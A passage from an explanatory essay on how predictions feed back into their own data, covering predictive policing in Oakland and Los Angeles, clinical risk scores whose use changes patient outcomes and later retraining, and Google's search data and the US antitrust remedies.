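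Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police drug records for every day of 2011, and described the software as "predicting future policing, not future crime". Its choices would have exposed Black residents to targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. This disparity came from bias in the records, without any feedback loop. To simulate a loop, they added 20 percent more crimes wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed those crimes back into it. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

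The 20 percent was an assumption, and no officer in Oakland followed these forecasts. The Markup (2021) points out that the study didn't use any predictions that PredPol had issued. Critics also questioned the estimates of drug use, which placed drug crimes at users' homes. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that the loop doesn't depend on those estimates. If patrols find extra crime where the algorithm sends them, even a representative set of records will become unrepresentative. That is right, but a simulation can't show how much extra crime patrols find.

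In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler gave the main reply to critics. They argued that most place-based systems learn from crimes the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, so any loop would lead patrols toward places where residents were already calling for help. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

The evidence came from trials that Mohler and colleagues ran in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, covering burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day the algorithm and a human crime analyst separately drew maps with boxes of the same size. Officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random, for the next 24 hours and didn't know there were two kinds. The trials covered 510 days in total across the three divisions.

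To measure accuracy without the effect of patrols, the researchers checked each map on days when officers were using the other one. In the Southwest division, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7 percent of the target crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1 percent, compared with 1 percent for randomly placed boxes, so the forecasts did contain information. In a similar test in two districts of Kent, England, where officers used neither map, the algorithm also beat the analyst, by 9.8 percent to 6.8 in one district and 6.8 to 4.0 in the other.

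When Southwest officers patrolled the algorithm's boxes, its accuracy fell from 4.7 percent (46 of 986 crimes) to 3.9 percent (38 of 981). The difference could easily be chance, but Mohler and colleagues expected a fall, because patrols should prevent some of the predicted crimes. Prevention makes the forecasts look less accurate, which is the reverse of the Oakland loop. The same thing happens to hospital risk scores when treatment works.

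The main result was a 7.4 percent drop in crime from patrols that followed the algorithm. Researchers estimated this by comparing each day's crime with the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes, rather than by comparing algorithm days with analyst days, so the evidence is weaker than the random assignment of days suggests. Officers went to the boxes when they had no calls to answer, so a quiet day would have both less crime and more patrol time even if the patrols prevented nothing. When the two kinds of day are compared directly, the Foothill division had 346 target crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. Brantingham and colleagues later said that the data couldn't distinguish the algorithm's 7.4 percent from the 3.5 percent they estimated for the analysts.

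Brantingham and colleagues then compared arrests on algorithm days and analyst days. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested didn't differ significantly, and total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days. Inside the boxes, there were roughly twice as many arrests on algorithm days. The researchers attribute this to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes, since arrests per crime were no higher there than in the analysts' boxes.

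This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did, but it can't show whether those maps were fair. The doubling of arrests also matters because those records would have drawn officers back if the software had learned from arrests. The software already tended to flag the same places repeatedly. Thirty days after a given forecast, 62 percent of the algorithm's boxes were still on the map, compared with 3 percent of the analyst's. Los Angeles avoided the Oakland result largely because of which crimes were fed into the software.

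*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, recommends making that choice deliberately and leaving out variables that could introduce bias. It also found that targeting temporary hot spots distributed patrols more fairly than relying on chronic ones, though this benefit might not carry over to larger programs.

### What police did with the forecasts

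The loop also needs officers to follow the forecasts, and often they didn't. The Markup could audit the software's accuracy in Plainfield, New Jersey, because the police there had almost completely ignored it. Officers visited the locations of 129 of the 23,760 predictions made between February and December 2018, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. Patrols couldn't have affected the outcomes of the other 23,631. Plainfield recorded 336 crimes of the predicted types in that period, and the software's predictions matched the time, place and type of 34 of them.

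The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported as its main finding that fewer than half a percent of Geolitica's predictions in Plainfield were right. That figure exaggerates the failure. The software issued 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded about one such crime a day, so even a perfect forecaster issuing that many would have been right only about 1.4 percent of the time. A better measure is the share of recorded crimes the software predicted, which was still poor at 34 of 336. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that the department dropped the software because officers hardly used it. However, Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the areas it flagged.

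In Los Angeles, officers usually visited the boxes only briefly. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected LAPD Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (March 2019) counted 24,247 visits in one month. About 74 percent lasted less than a minute, and many were probably officers driving through. The two boxes with the most recorded patrol time contained police facilities. The department's two systems for tracking patrol time also gave very different totals. For one area, one recorded 3,877 hours in a year and the other 901. The inspector general gave up on comparing patrol time with crime, so after eight years the department couldn't tell whether the forecasts were working.

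The Markup found a similar pattern in 11 other departments that shared arrest records. Arrest rates in a given area were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. None of the departments it asked could name an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction. The police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. These findings are fairly strong evidence against a powerful feedback loop in those departments, though brief visits and unrecorded stops could still have affected residents.

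The LAPD stopped using PredPol in April 2020. Activists had campaigned against it for years, but BuzzFeed News reported that in a memo the chief blamed the pandemic's financial effects. By autumn 2023, Geolitica was preparing to shut down at the end of the year, though it had not announced this on its website. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a patrol-management product called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. Geolitica had already been offering cheaper plans without automated forecasts, and San Ramon, California, chose one.

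Some cities have responded to crime analysis with measures other than patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, a method called risk terrain modeling, which compares crime with land use, showed that many aggravated assaults took place in vacant lots. A housing organization used the results to decide which lots to build on, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. Unlike patrolling a lot, building on it doesn't produce arrest records that feed into the next forecast.

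### The European ban

Some police systems make forecasts about people instead of places. Lum and Isaac describe the case of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man in Chicago with no violent record. A police commander visited him in 2013 to warn him against committing further crimes. McDaniel was one of about 400 people on a "heat list" that the department had drawn up from arrest data and location.

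The European Union's AI Act restricts this kind of forecast. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 5(1)(d) bans assessing a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. The word "solely" limits the ban, as it does in the law on credit scores. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a system may support a human assessment that rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. The Act treats such a system as high-risk, which carries extra duties, instead of banning it.

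The same guidelines exclude location-based crime prediction from the ban. A list like Chicago's could be illegal in the EU if it relied on profiling alone, but the ban would not stop a department from running PredPol on drug arrests. The ban treats forecasts about people and places differently, although a feedback loop can arise with either if the training data come from patrols.

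## Clinical risk scores: predictions that change treatment

Doctors use medical forecasts to decide whom to treat, so these forecasts often change the outcome itself, whereas a crime forecast may change only the records. By influencing treatment, a medical forecast can cause or prevent the event it predicts, and the hospital's records may not show which happened.

### Withdrawn treatment and prevented shock

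Suppose a patient is in a coma after a cardiac arrest, and a model gives a very low chance of recovery. The doctors and the family agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The forecast then counts as correct, even if the patient would have woken up a week later. Fybish and Susnjak use mortality models of this kind as their main example of a self-fulfilling prediction in medicine.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates forecasts that change the outcome from forecasts that change only how it comes about. If the coma patient would have died anyway, the forecast affected only the manner of death. The difference matters morally, but doctors usually can't tell which kind of forecast they made, because nobody sees what would have happened if treatment had continued. Either way, they lose the chance to find out whether the forecast was wrong. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies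 in Practical and Automated Prediction* adds that a run of true predictions makes the predictor seem reliable, so people have less reason to look for mistakes.

Retraining can make such an error permanent. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that rations ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10 percent predicted chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9 percent chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so from 2020 to 2025 these patients don't get ECMO, and they die. The next version, trained on those years, predicts zero. ECMO technology may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of them, but the hospital has no way of noticing.

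*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. That could work where doctors often overrule the model. In the ECMO example, everyone follows the rule, so there are no such patients.

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the opposite case, an alert that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure never falls, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. The better the treatment works, the more false alarms there seem to be, and doctors may stop trusting an alert that is saving lives. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently staff act on the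 alerts. If staff nearly always act on them and the model seems to be getting worse, the treatment may be working.

### A score that harms patients and still looks accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a hospital's usual accuracy check would miss harm. Their setting is deliberately simple. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, and there is one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. Before the model arrives, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold.

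Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group of patients does worse after its deployment than under the old policy. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC ("area under the curve"), their measure of accuracy, stays the same or rises after deployment. The AUC is how often the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

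The paper's main example is a cancer center that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and it reserves the treatment for patients with the best outlook, who are those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing tumors. Of those with slow-growing tumors, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

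| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model (everyone treated) | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After the model (only slow-growing treated) | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

With a yes-or-no feature, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumors and the share of the dead who had fast-growing ones. These shares rise from 60 percent each before the change to 75 and 67 percent after it. Twenty more people have died, and the model is better at distinguishing survivors from those who died because its use widened the survival gap between patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumors.

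Conversely, a sepsis alert's AUC can fall because the alert helps patients. Suppose an alert flags 100 of 200 patients, and without early treatment 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would go into shock. Treating the flagged patients early cuts the 40 to 15, which prevents 25 cases of shock but lowers the AUC from 0.70 to 0.56. A hospital that judged both models by AUC would keep the radiotherapy score and withdraw the sepsis alert.

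In one common situation, a model always passes the AUC check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the AUC can't fall after deployment if the treatment harms nobody's chances of survival and doctors reserve it for patients with the best outlook. This is true whether everyone was treated before, so that some patients lose a useful treatment, or no one was, so that some patients gain the treatment. The result also holds whatever the AUC was on the original records, so even a successful validation at another hospital wouldn't show that the model will help.

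Checking calibration is more informative, but it doesn't settle the question. The radiotherapy model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive, and only 20 percent did. The sepsis alert predicted shock in 40 percent of flagged patients, and only 15 percent had it. A calibration check would show a change in both cases. van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment must have left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference, so such a model is useless for deciding on treatment.

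The hospital could remove the warning sign by retraining the radiotherapy model. The new version would predict 60 and 20 percent, doctors would keep treating the same patients, and both predictions would come true. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, but its use would still lead to 20 extra deaths in every 200 patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues derived these results mathematically, without patient data, so the results can't show how often hospitals make this mistake. In their simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC, and the harm didn't require unusually strong treatment effects. Doctors do use scores in this way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment expected to be futile.

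### Retraining on records that earlier models changed

Two groups of researchers used real intensive-care records to simulate a hospital that collects more data as it keeps using a model. They found that the new data could make the model worse, even though more data should help the hospital build a better one.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used 130,000 admissions to hospitals in New York and Boston to study models whose correct alarms prevent deaths. In one simulation, they divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and deployed it in the next. Whenever the model correctly predicted a death, there was a fixed chance that staff would act and the patient would live, in which case the researchers changed the record from death to survival. They then retrained the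 model on the altered records, which now paired the dangerous combination of test results with survival.

Each model in the simulation was set to catch 90 percent of deaths, then measured for specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. When only 5 percent of correct alarms saved a life, one round of retraining lowered specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, which raised false alarms from 56 to 73 in every 100 survivors. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Most of the decline came in the first one or two rounds. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 with no influence, 0.48 when 5 percent of correct alarms saved a life and 0.41 when half of them did, so most of the drop occurred with only a small amount of influence. These declines came both from prevented deaths and from the simulation's assumption that 1 percent of the patients whom the model correctly cleared would die because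 staff neglected them.

Acting on one model's predictions can also degrade the training data for another model. In a second simulation, the New York hospitals first used a model to predict kidney injury and later built one to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney alarms led to effective treatment, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the records, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), the published version of the study, also reports that two models used at the same time reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent, because acting on one model's prediction changes the patient the other is assessing.

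Vaid and colleagues tried two fixes. One added a note to the record whenever staff had acted on a prediction, and the other dropped those patients from the training data. Both helped, but neither restored the lost specificity. In the kidney simulation, neither made a noticeable difference when the alarms were highly effective. Both also require hospitals to track which predictions staff acted on. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid describes the alternative to this tracking as a "model-eat-model world" and urges health systems to start doing it.

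*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) examines false alarms that cause deaths. In its scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die, the doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The false alarm then appears in the records as a correct prediction. The study tested this scenario on records of about 31,000 stays at the Boston hospital, where roughly 10 percent of patients died.

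The researchers started with a false positive rate of 20 percent, so the model flagged a fifth of the patients who would have survived. After each update, they reset the alarm threshold to keep that rate at 20 percent on the accumulated records. But some patients recorded as deaths would have lived without the model. On separate test data that the model hadn't influenced, the false positive rate rose with each update while the AUC stayed level. With another type of model, a version trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated outperformed one updated every year. Without the feedback, yearly updating was much better. Refitting on only the latest year, which earlier research had recommended to keep up with changes at the hospital, was among the worst choices.

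Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die anyway, and the model would wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. If doctors followed every alarm and all 180 died, deaths would nearly triple, to 280, and a hospital would surely notice. The realistic danger is a smaller number of errors that nobody can identify.

Skeptical doctors slowed the damage in the simulations. A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), compared two ways of halving the number of errors that reach the records. A model with a 20 percent false positive rate degraded less when users caught half its errors at random than a model with a 10 percent rate did when users followed it blindly. So an overseer who sometimes disagrees with the model protects its later versions as well as the patient. That protection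 weakens if a good track record persuades doctors to stop disagreeing.

The 2020 paper also proposes a test for the problem. The hospital measures the share of deaths that the model had flagged, both before and after deployment, and treats a significant rise as a warning. Most overseers would take that rise as evidence that the model was improving.

### Leaving some patients without a score

To update a score safely, a hospital needs to know what would happen to patients if doctors didn't have the score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes calculating no score for a randomly chosen group of patients. These patients get ordinary care, and the hospital trains the next version only on their records. A proposed design for AI oracles also withholds some predictions, for a similar reason.

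A risk score can be stable under retraining and still lead doctors to undertreat. Suppose a patient's risk of a blood clot is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with full treatment. Repeated retraining might settle on a score of 30 percent. Doctors respond to that score with a milder treatment, which leaves the actual risk at 30 percent, so the score is correct. But the patient would have been better off if the score had shown the untreated risk of 50 percent, because doctors would probably have given the full treatment.

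Doctors mostly leave patients untreated because their scores are low, so patients who got a score but no treatment aren't a representative group to learn from. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, a team from the University of California, San Francisco, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), warn that monitoring only untreated patients can also produce false alarms about a model's performance.

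Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compared strategies by their excess harm, meaning the harm beyond what would occur if the score were always perfectly accurate. They assumed that true risks drift over time, so the score needs updating, and that a more accurate score prevents more harm. With a hold-out set and suitably frequent updates, excess harm grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. If the hospital never updates the score, or retrains it on patients whose treatment the score influenced, excess harm grows at least in proportion to N. In a population a thousand times larger, excess harm would therefore be at most about a hundred times greater with hold-out sets, and at least a thousand times greater without them.

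The worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk by about 37 percent but has slight risks itself, so doctors give it mainly to women at high risk. If a region has 80,000 pregnancies a year and updates the score every five years, the best hold-out set would contain about 10,300 of the 400,000 women, or 2.6 percent. This estimate used a learning curve from synthetic data. A second method gave about 13,300 women.

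The paper's estimates imply perhaps 20 or 30 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the women without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that the method "appears ethically tenuous", but argue that the alternative is an inaccurate score for everyone. This is a strong argument about total harm, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks a hospital may never withhold a useful score from one patient to benefit later ones. The researchers accept that hospitals with that view can't use hold-out sets and will have to use a worse score. The method is easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care is often adequate and a mistake does little harm.

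Doctors can also undermine the method without meaning to. If they learn from scored patients which signs lead to a high risk score, they may start treating unscored patients the same way. Assigning each doctor only scored or only unscored patients would reduce this problem.

### Trials, treatment forecasts and rules on updates

Random assignment can also show whether a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomized trials, which randomly assign groups of caregivers to have access to the model or not, then compare their patients' outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would reveal the extra deaths directly, regardless of the AUC. Comparing patients before and after the launch gives weaker evidence, because other treatments and policies may have changed at the same time. Hospitals often run a "silent trial" first, in which the model makes predictions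 that clinicians don't see. This can measure the model's accuracy, but Adam and colleagues point out in their 2022 follow-up that it can't detect errors that arise only when people act on the predictions.

Randomized trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed. Balcarcel and colleagues think this makes trials impractical for models that hospitals update continually. They also report that, despite extensive research, few intensive-care models have improved patient outcomes. A trial that also records treatment decisions can help show whether a disappointing result arose because doctors ignored the model or because it led them to the wrong treatment, which are problems that need different fixes.

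Another option is a "prediction under intervention" model, which estimates the outcome separately for each possible treatment. For the cancer center, it would estimate a 60 percent chance of survival for patients with slow-growing tumors, with or without radiotherapy. For patients with fast-growing tumors, it would estimate 40 percent with radiotherapy and 20 percent without. The center could then stop giving radiotherapy for slow-growing tumors, which would spare 100 people the side effects without causing any more deaths. Such models need data from large randomized trials, or records complete enough to rule out hidden differences between treated and untreated patients.

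Regulators have paid more attention to whether a model stays accurate. The FDA's 2023 guiding principles describe "predetermined change control plans", which let a manufacturer set out certain future updates in its original application instead of seeking a new approval for each one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the monitoring in these principles, the FDA's 2021 principles and a European Medicines Agency paper centers on predictive performance. A regulator who relied on the AUC alone would accept the radiotherapy score and question the sepsis alert.

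Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the European Union treated every update as a new score that needed its own approval. They worried that the more flexible American approach could let bias from retraining go unnoticed. Requiring approval each time gives regulators more chances to catch this bias, but only if they ask how earlier versions affected the training data. According to Balcarcel and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how treatment prompted by a model might affect its later performance.

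Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that a risk score prescribing a particular treatment would fall under the United Kingdom's medical device regulation. They add that many developers there therefore offer their scores for information only, which leaves the treatment decision to doctors.

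## Web search: measured influence, accumulated data and a court's remedy

A search engine also leaves the decision to its user. It predicts which pages the user wants and lists the most likely first, and the user chooses what to click. Those clicks help the engine rank results for the next person who types the same words. Researchers have measured how strongly the predictions influence people and how much the extra data improves the predictions.

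People who search aren't overseers in the way a loan officer is, because they have no formal authority over the ranking. If they distrust it, they can only scroll further down or try another search engine. Courts and regulators are the closest thing Google has to overseers. A US judge and the European Commission have both ordered the company to share some of its data with rivals.

### How far a ranking moves clicks

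Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure influence. Performative power is the most that a predictor's operator could change people's behavior, on average, by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] across all users u

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the operator switched to algorithm f, and dist is the distance between the two. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a company that could alter traffic by changing its published predictions. Suppose the company could move at most a quarter of drivers to a different road by switching algorithms. If dist is 1 for a driver who changes roads and 0 for one who doesn't, the company's performative power is 0.25.

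The company has performative power even if it never uses it. An antitrust case usually begins by defining a market, which is hard for a free service funded by advertisers. Measuring performative power doesn't require that step, and an investigator doesn't need to know how the algorithm works. The measured effect of any one change gives a minimum for this power, since the operator's most powerful option must have at least that much effect.

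Hardt and colleagues also proved that an operator's performative power sets an upper bound on what it can gain by steering, so an operator with little of this power can hardly do better than fit its model to the data it already has. One with a lot may profit from making people more predictable, for instance by rewarding video makers whose output is consistent.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured such a minimum for Google. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results before people saw them, and 85 volunteers used it for their ordinary searches between September 2023 and January 2024. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two results, or hide the ads and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, and feedback from an early test gave no sign that users noticed. The researchers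 excluded each person's first four days, when people might have been conscious of taking part, which left about 45,600 clicks, almost all on Google.

Google's top result normally got 43 percent of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24 percent.

| Change to the page | Share of its clicks the top result loses |
|---|---|
| Down one place | 44% |
| Down two places | more than 50% |
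| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Ads and shopping box added | 44% |
| Down one place, shopping box added | 53% |
| Down one place, ads and shopping box added | 66% |

The last four rows cover only searches for which Google showed a shopping box, about 3 percent of the total. The extension could hide boxes and ads but not add them, so the researchers compared pages with and without them.

They chose these changes to resemble the conduct at issue in an earlier antitrust case against Google. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favoring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down the page, often by several places, and displayed its own in a prominent box.

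Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. If a search engine's ranking were judged only by clicks, the clicks could therefore support several different rankings, all of which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe as close to performatively stable. Google's own order was still informative, because its top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved them there.

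The sample was small, and the researchers recruited people they trusted. But the Commission had found a similar loss for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, so the effect probably isn't unique to these volunteers. The experiment can't show how people would respond to months of worse rankings. There may be a limit to what they will accept. A similar experiment on Bing during the Commission's investigation ended after one week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

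### When more data stops helping

Google's power over clicks would matter less if a rival could easily match its predictions. That depends partly on how much of the quality of Google's predictions comes from accumulated data. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) models companies that use data to predict things such as customer demand. Better predictions lead to better products, which sell more, and each sale produces more data. This feedback loop can give a company increasing returns while its data are scarce. But each extra observation adds less than the one before, and this effect dominates once data are abundant.

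Suppose a search engine is estimating how useful a page is for a certain query. Before it has any clicks, its uncertainty, measured as a variance, is 1. Each click is a noisy signal with a variance of 10. Precision is one divided by the variance, and the precisions of independent signals add up, so after n clicks the remaining variance is:

1 / (1 + n/10)

Some of what people want is also unpredictable no matter how much data the engine has, so the last column of this table adds an unlearnable variance of 0.20.

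| Clicks on record | Remaining variance | Total with unlearnable part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The first 10 clicks remove half of the learnable variance, while going from 100 to 1,000 clicks removes only another 8 percent. Ten million clicks would still leave a total of 0.20. The same kind of floor limits companies that sell AI forecasts, however many past questions they collect.

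The increasing returns come from how users respond, which the table leaves out. Suppose the engine gets one click a month on this query for each 1% of the learnable variance it has removed, up to 100 clicks. With 2 clicks on record it gets 17 a month, with 10 it gets 50, with 100 it gets 91, and with 1,000 it gets 99. A small engine would gain a lot from more data but collects little at first, while a large one has little left to gain.

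Farboodi and Veldkamp call the worst case a poverty trap, in which a company with little data earns too little to produce much, and so collects little data. A new company may have to lose money at first to get data. They compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became very profitable. The model also helps explain why companies give away expensive services such as apps, in effect in exchange for customers' data.

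Data also lose value when what a company predicts keeps changing. Suppose a month of change adds 0.10 to the variance. Without new clicks, the variance rises from 0.01 to 0.11 for an engine that had 1,000 clicks, and from 0.50 to 0.60 for one that had 10. To return to its earlier variance, the larger engine needs about 920 new clicks and the smaller one needs three or four. An old archive may therefore be valuable for recipes but nearly worthless for this week's news, where an engine needs a steady flow of current users.

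The companies in this model are small competitors that take prices as given, so the model doesn't show whether one dominant company could use data to keep others out. For some parameter values, returns diminish from the start. The arithmetic also assumes that signals are unbiased, but clicks favor whatever the engine ranked first, and as with patrol records, collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias.

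### What Google's data would be worth to Bing

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Microsoft's records to estimate how much additional click data helps Bing. They sampled 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of anyone entering in the previous year, then followed each term for a year as searches came in. They measured quality by how often people clicked on the top result. Any result gets extra clicks for being in first place, but this can't explain an improvement because they measured the same position throughout.

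The researchers counted only changes in the click rate that they could attribute to a change in the top result. Comparing all early searches with later ones would have been misleading, because people who look up a news event late may already know about it and only want to check the date, so they click less.

Allcott and colleagues found that extra data helped, but with diminishing returns that were close to logarithmic. Their estimates imply that each doubling of the number of searches raises the click rate by about half a percentage point, and that Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent if it had Google's data. They compare their results with two earlier estimates. A 2017 study by He and colleagues found that going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised the click rate by about 2 percentage points, where the newer estimates imply 1.5. A 2023 study by Schaefer and Sapi found that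 going from 1 search to 5,000 raised it by 3 to 5 points, where the newer estimates imply 6.1.

Google has long argued that additional data quickly becomes less useful, but this argument is weaker for rare searches. On Bing, 38.7 percent of searches are for terms that people enter fewer than 100 times a year, so even a large search engine has little data on many of the searches it receives.

Better results help Bing only if they bring in users. Allcott and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with 2,354 people. They paid some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and for part of that group a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. These users rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's market share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are also consistent with a loss of up to 9 points. Worse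 predictions clearly lowered users' trust but may have had little effect on how much they used Bing.

Experience with Bing made more difference. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a default search engine, 1.2 percent switched to Bing. A third of those who had switched for the $10 chose to stay with Bing after the two weeks. Inattention mattered too. The researchers paid another group to make Bing their default for only two days, and 46 percent of those who accepted were still using it two months later. Of those who kept Bing, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Users' freedom to leave can therefore be a weak restraint on a company whose product is already the default.

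Allcott and colleagues then simulated the US desktop market with only Google and Bing. When Google had to share its click and query data, its market share stayed at 88.9 percent. When every browser started with Bing and, two weeks later, asked users to choose a search engine, Google's share fell to about 74 percent.

The researchers describe the data-sharing result as speculative. They estimated the value of data only from new search terms, and they didn't model how Google might respond. Bing already has years of clicks. A start-up with almost none would gain more from each additional click, so Google's data might be worth much more to it. Microsoft supplied the search records, three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had consulted for Google in litigation.

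### United States v. Google

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search and in the text ads that appear beside search results. According to Fortune (2025), the main offense was paying device makers such as Apple to make Google the default search engine. The court put these payments and those to browser companies at about $26 billion a year in total.

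Mehta described a loop much like the one in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and Mehta found that user data improved its search engine at every stage. A small search engine can't learn from clicks on queries that its users never enter. In one analysis from the case, 93 percent of 3.7 million distinct queries appeared only on Google and about 5 percent only on Bing.

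Allcott and colleagues note that the ruling also cited internal Google experiments suggesting that the company could make its results much worse without losing much revenue. This is evidence of Google's power over its users, but it's also a reason to doubt that a rival with slightly better results would draw many of them away.

Mehta issued his remedies in September 2025. He declined to break up Google, and he let it keep paying for default placement, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts for six years. According to a December 2025 opinion by the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), Google must give competitors certain user data and information about its search index, which is its record of web pages. It must also syndicate its search results and text ads so that competitors can show them on their own sites. A technical committee helps enforce the order.

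Both sides appealed. Google asked Mehta to suspend the sharing and syndication requirements in the meantime, arguing that they could hurt advertisers and threaten users' privacy, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. He refused in May 2026, but Google can ask again. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that he refused because sharing was still months away and nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm it might do.

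In October, Google asked the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The states that sued want the court to go further than Mehta and ban payments for default placement. Without a ban, they argue, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

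Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that the courts found Google had broken the law but let it keep the tools it uses to compete. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs on the government's side. The Bing experiments support part of this criticism, since they suggest that default placement protects Google's market share far more than its extra click data does.

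### The rare queries

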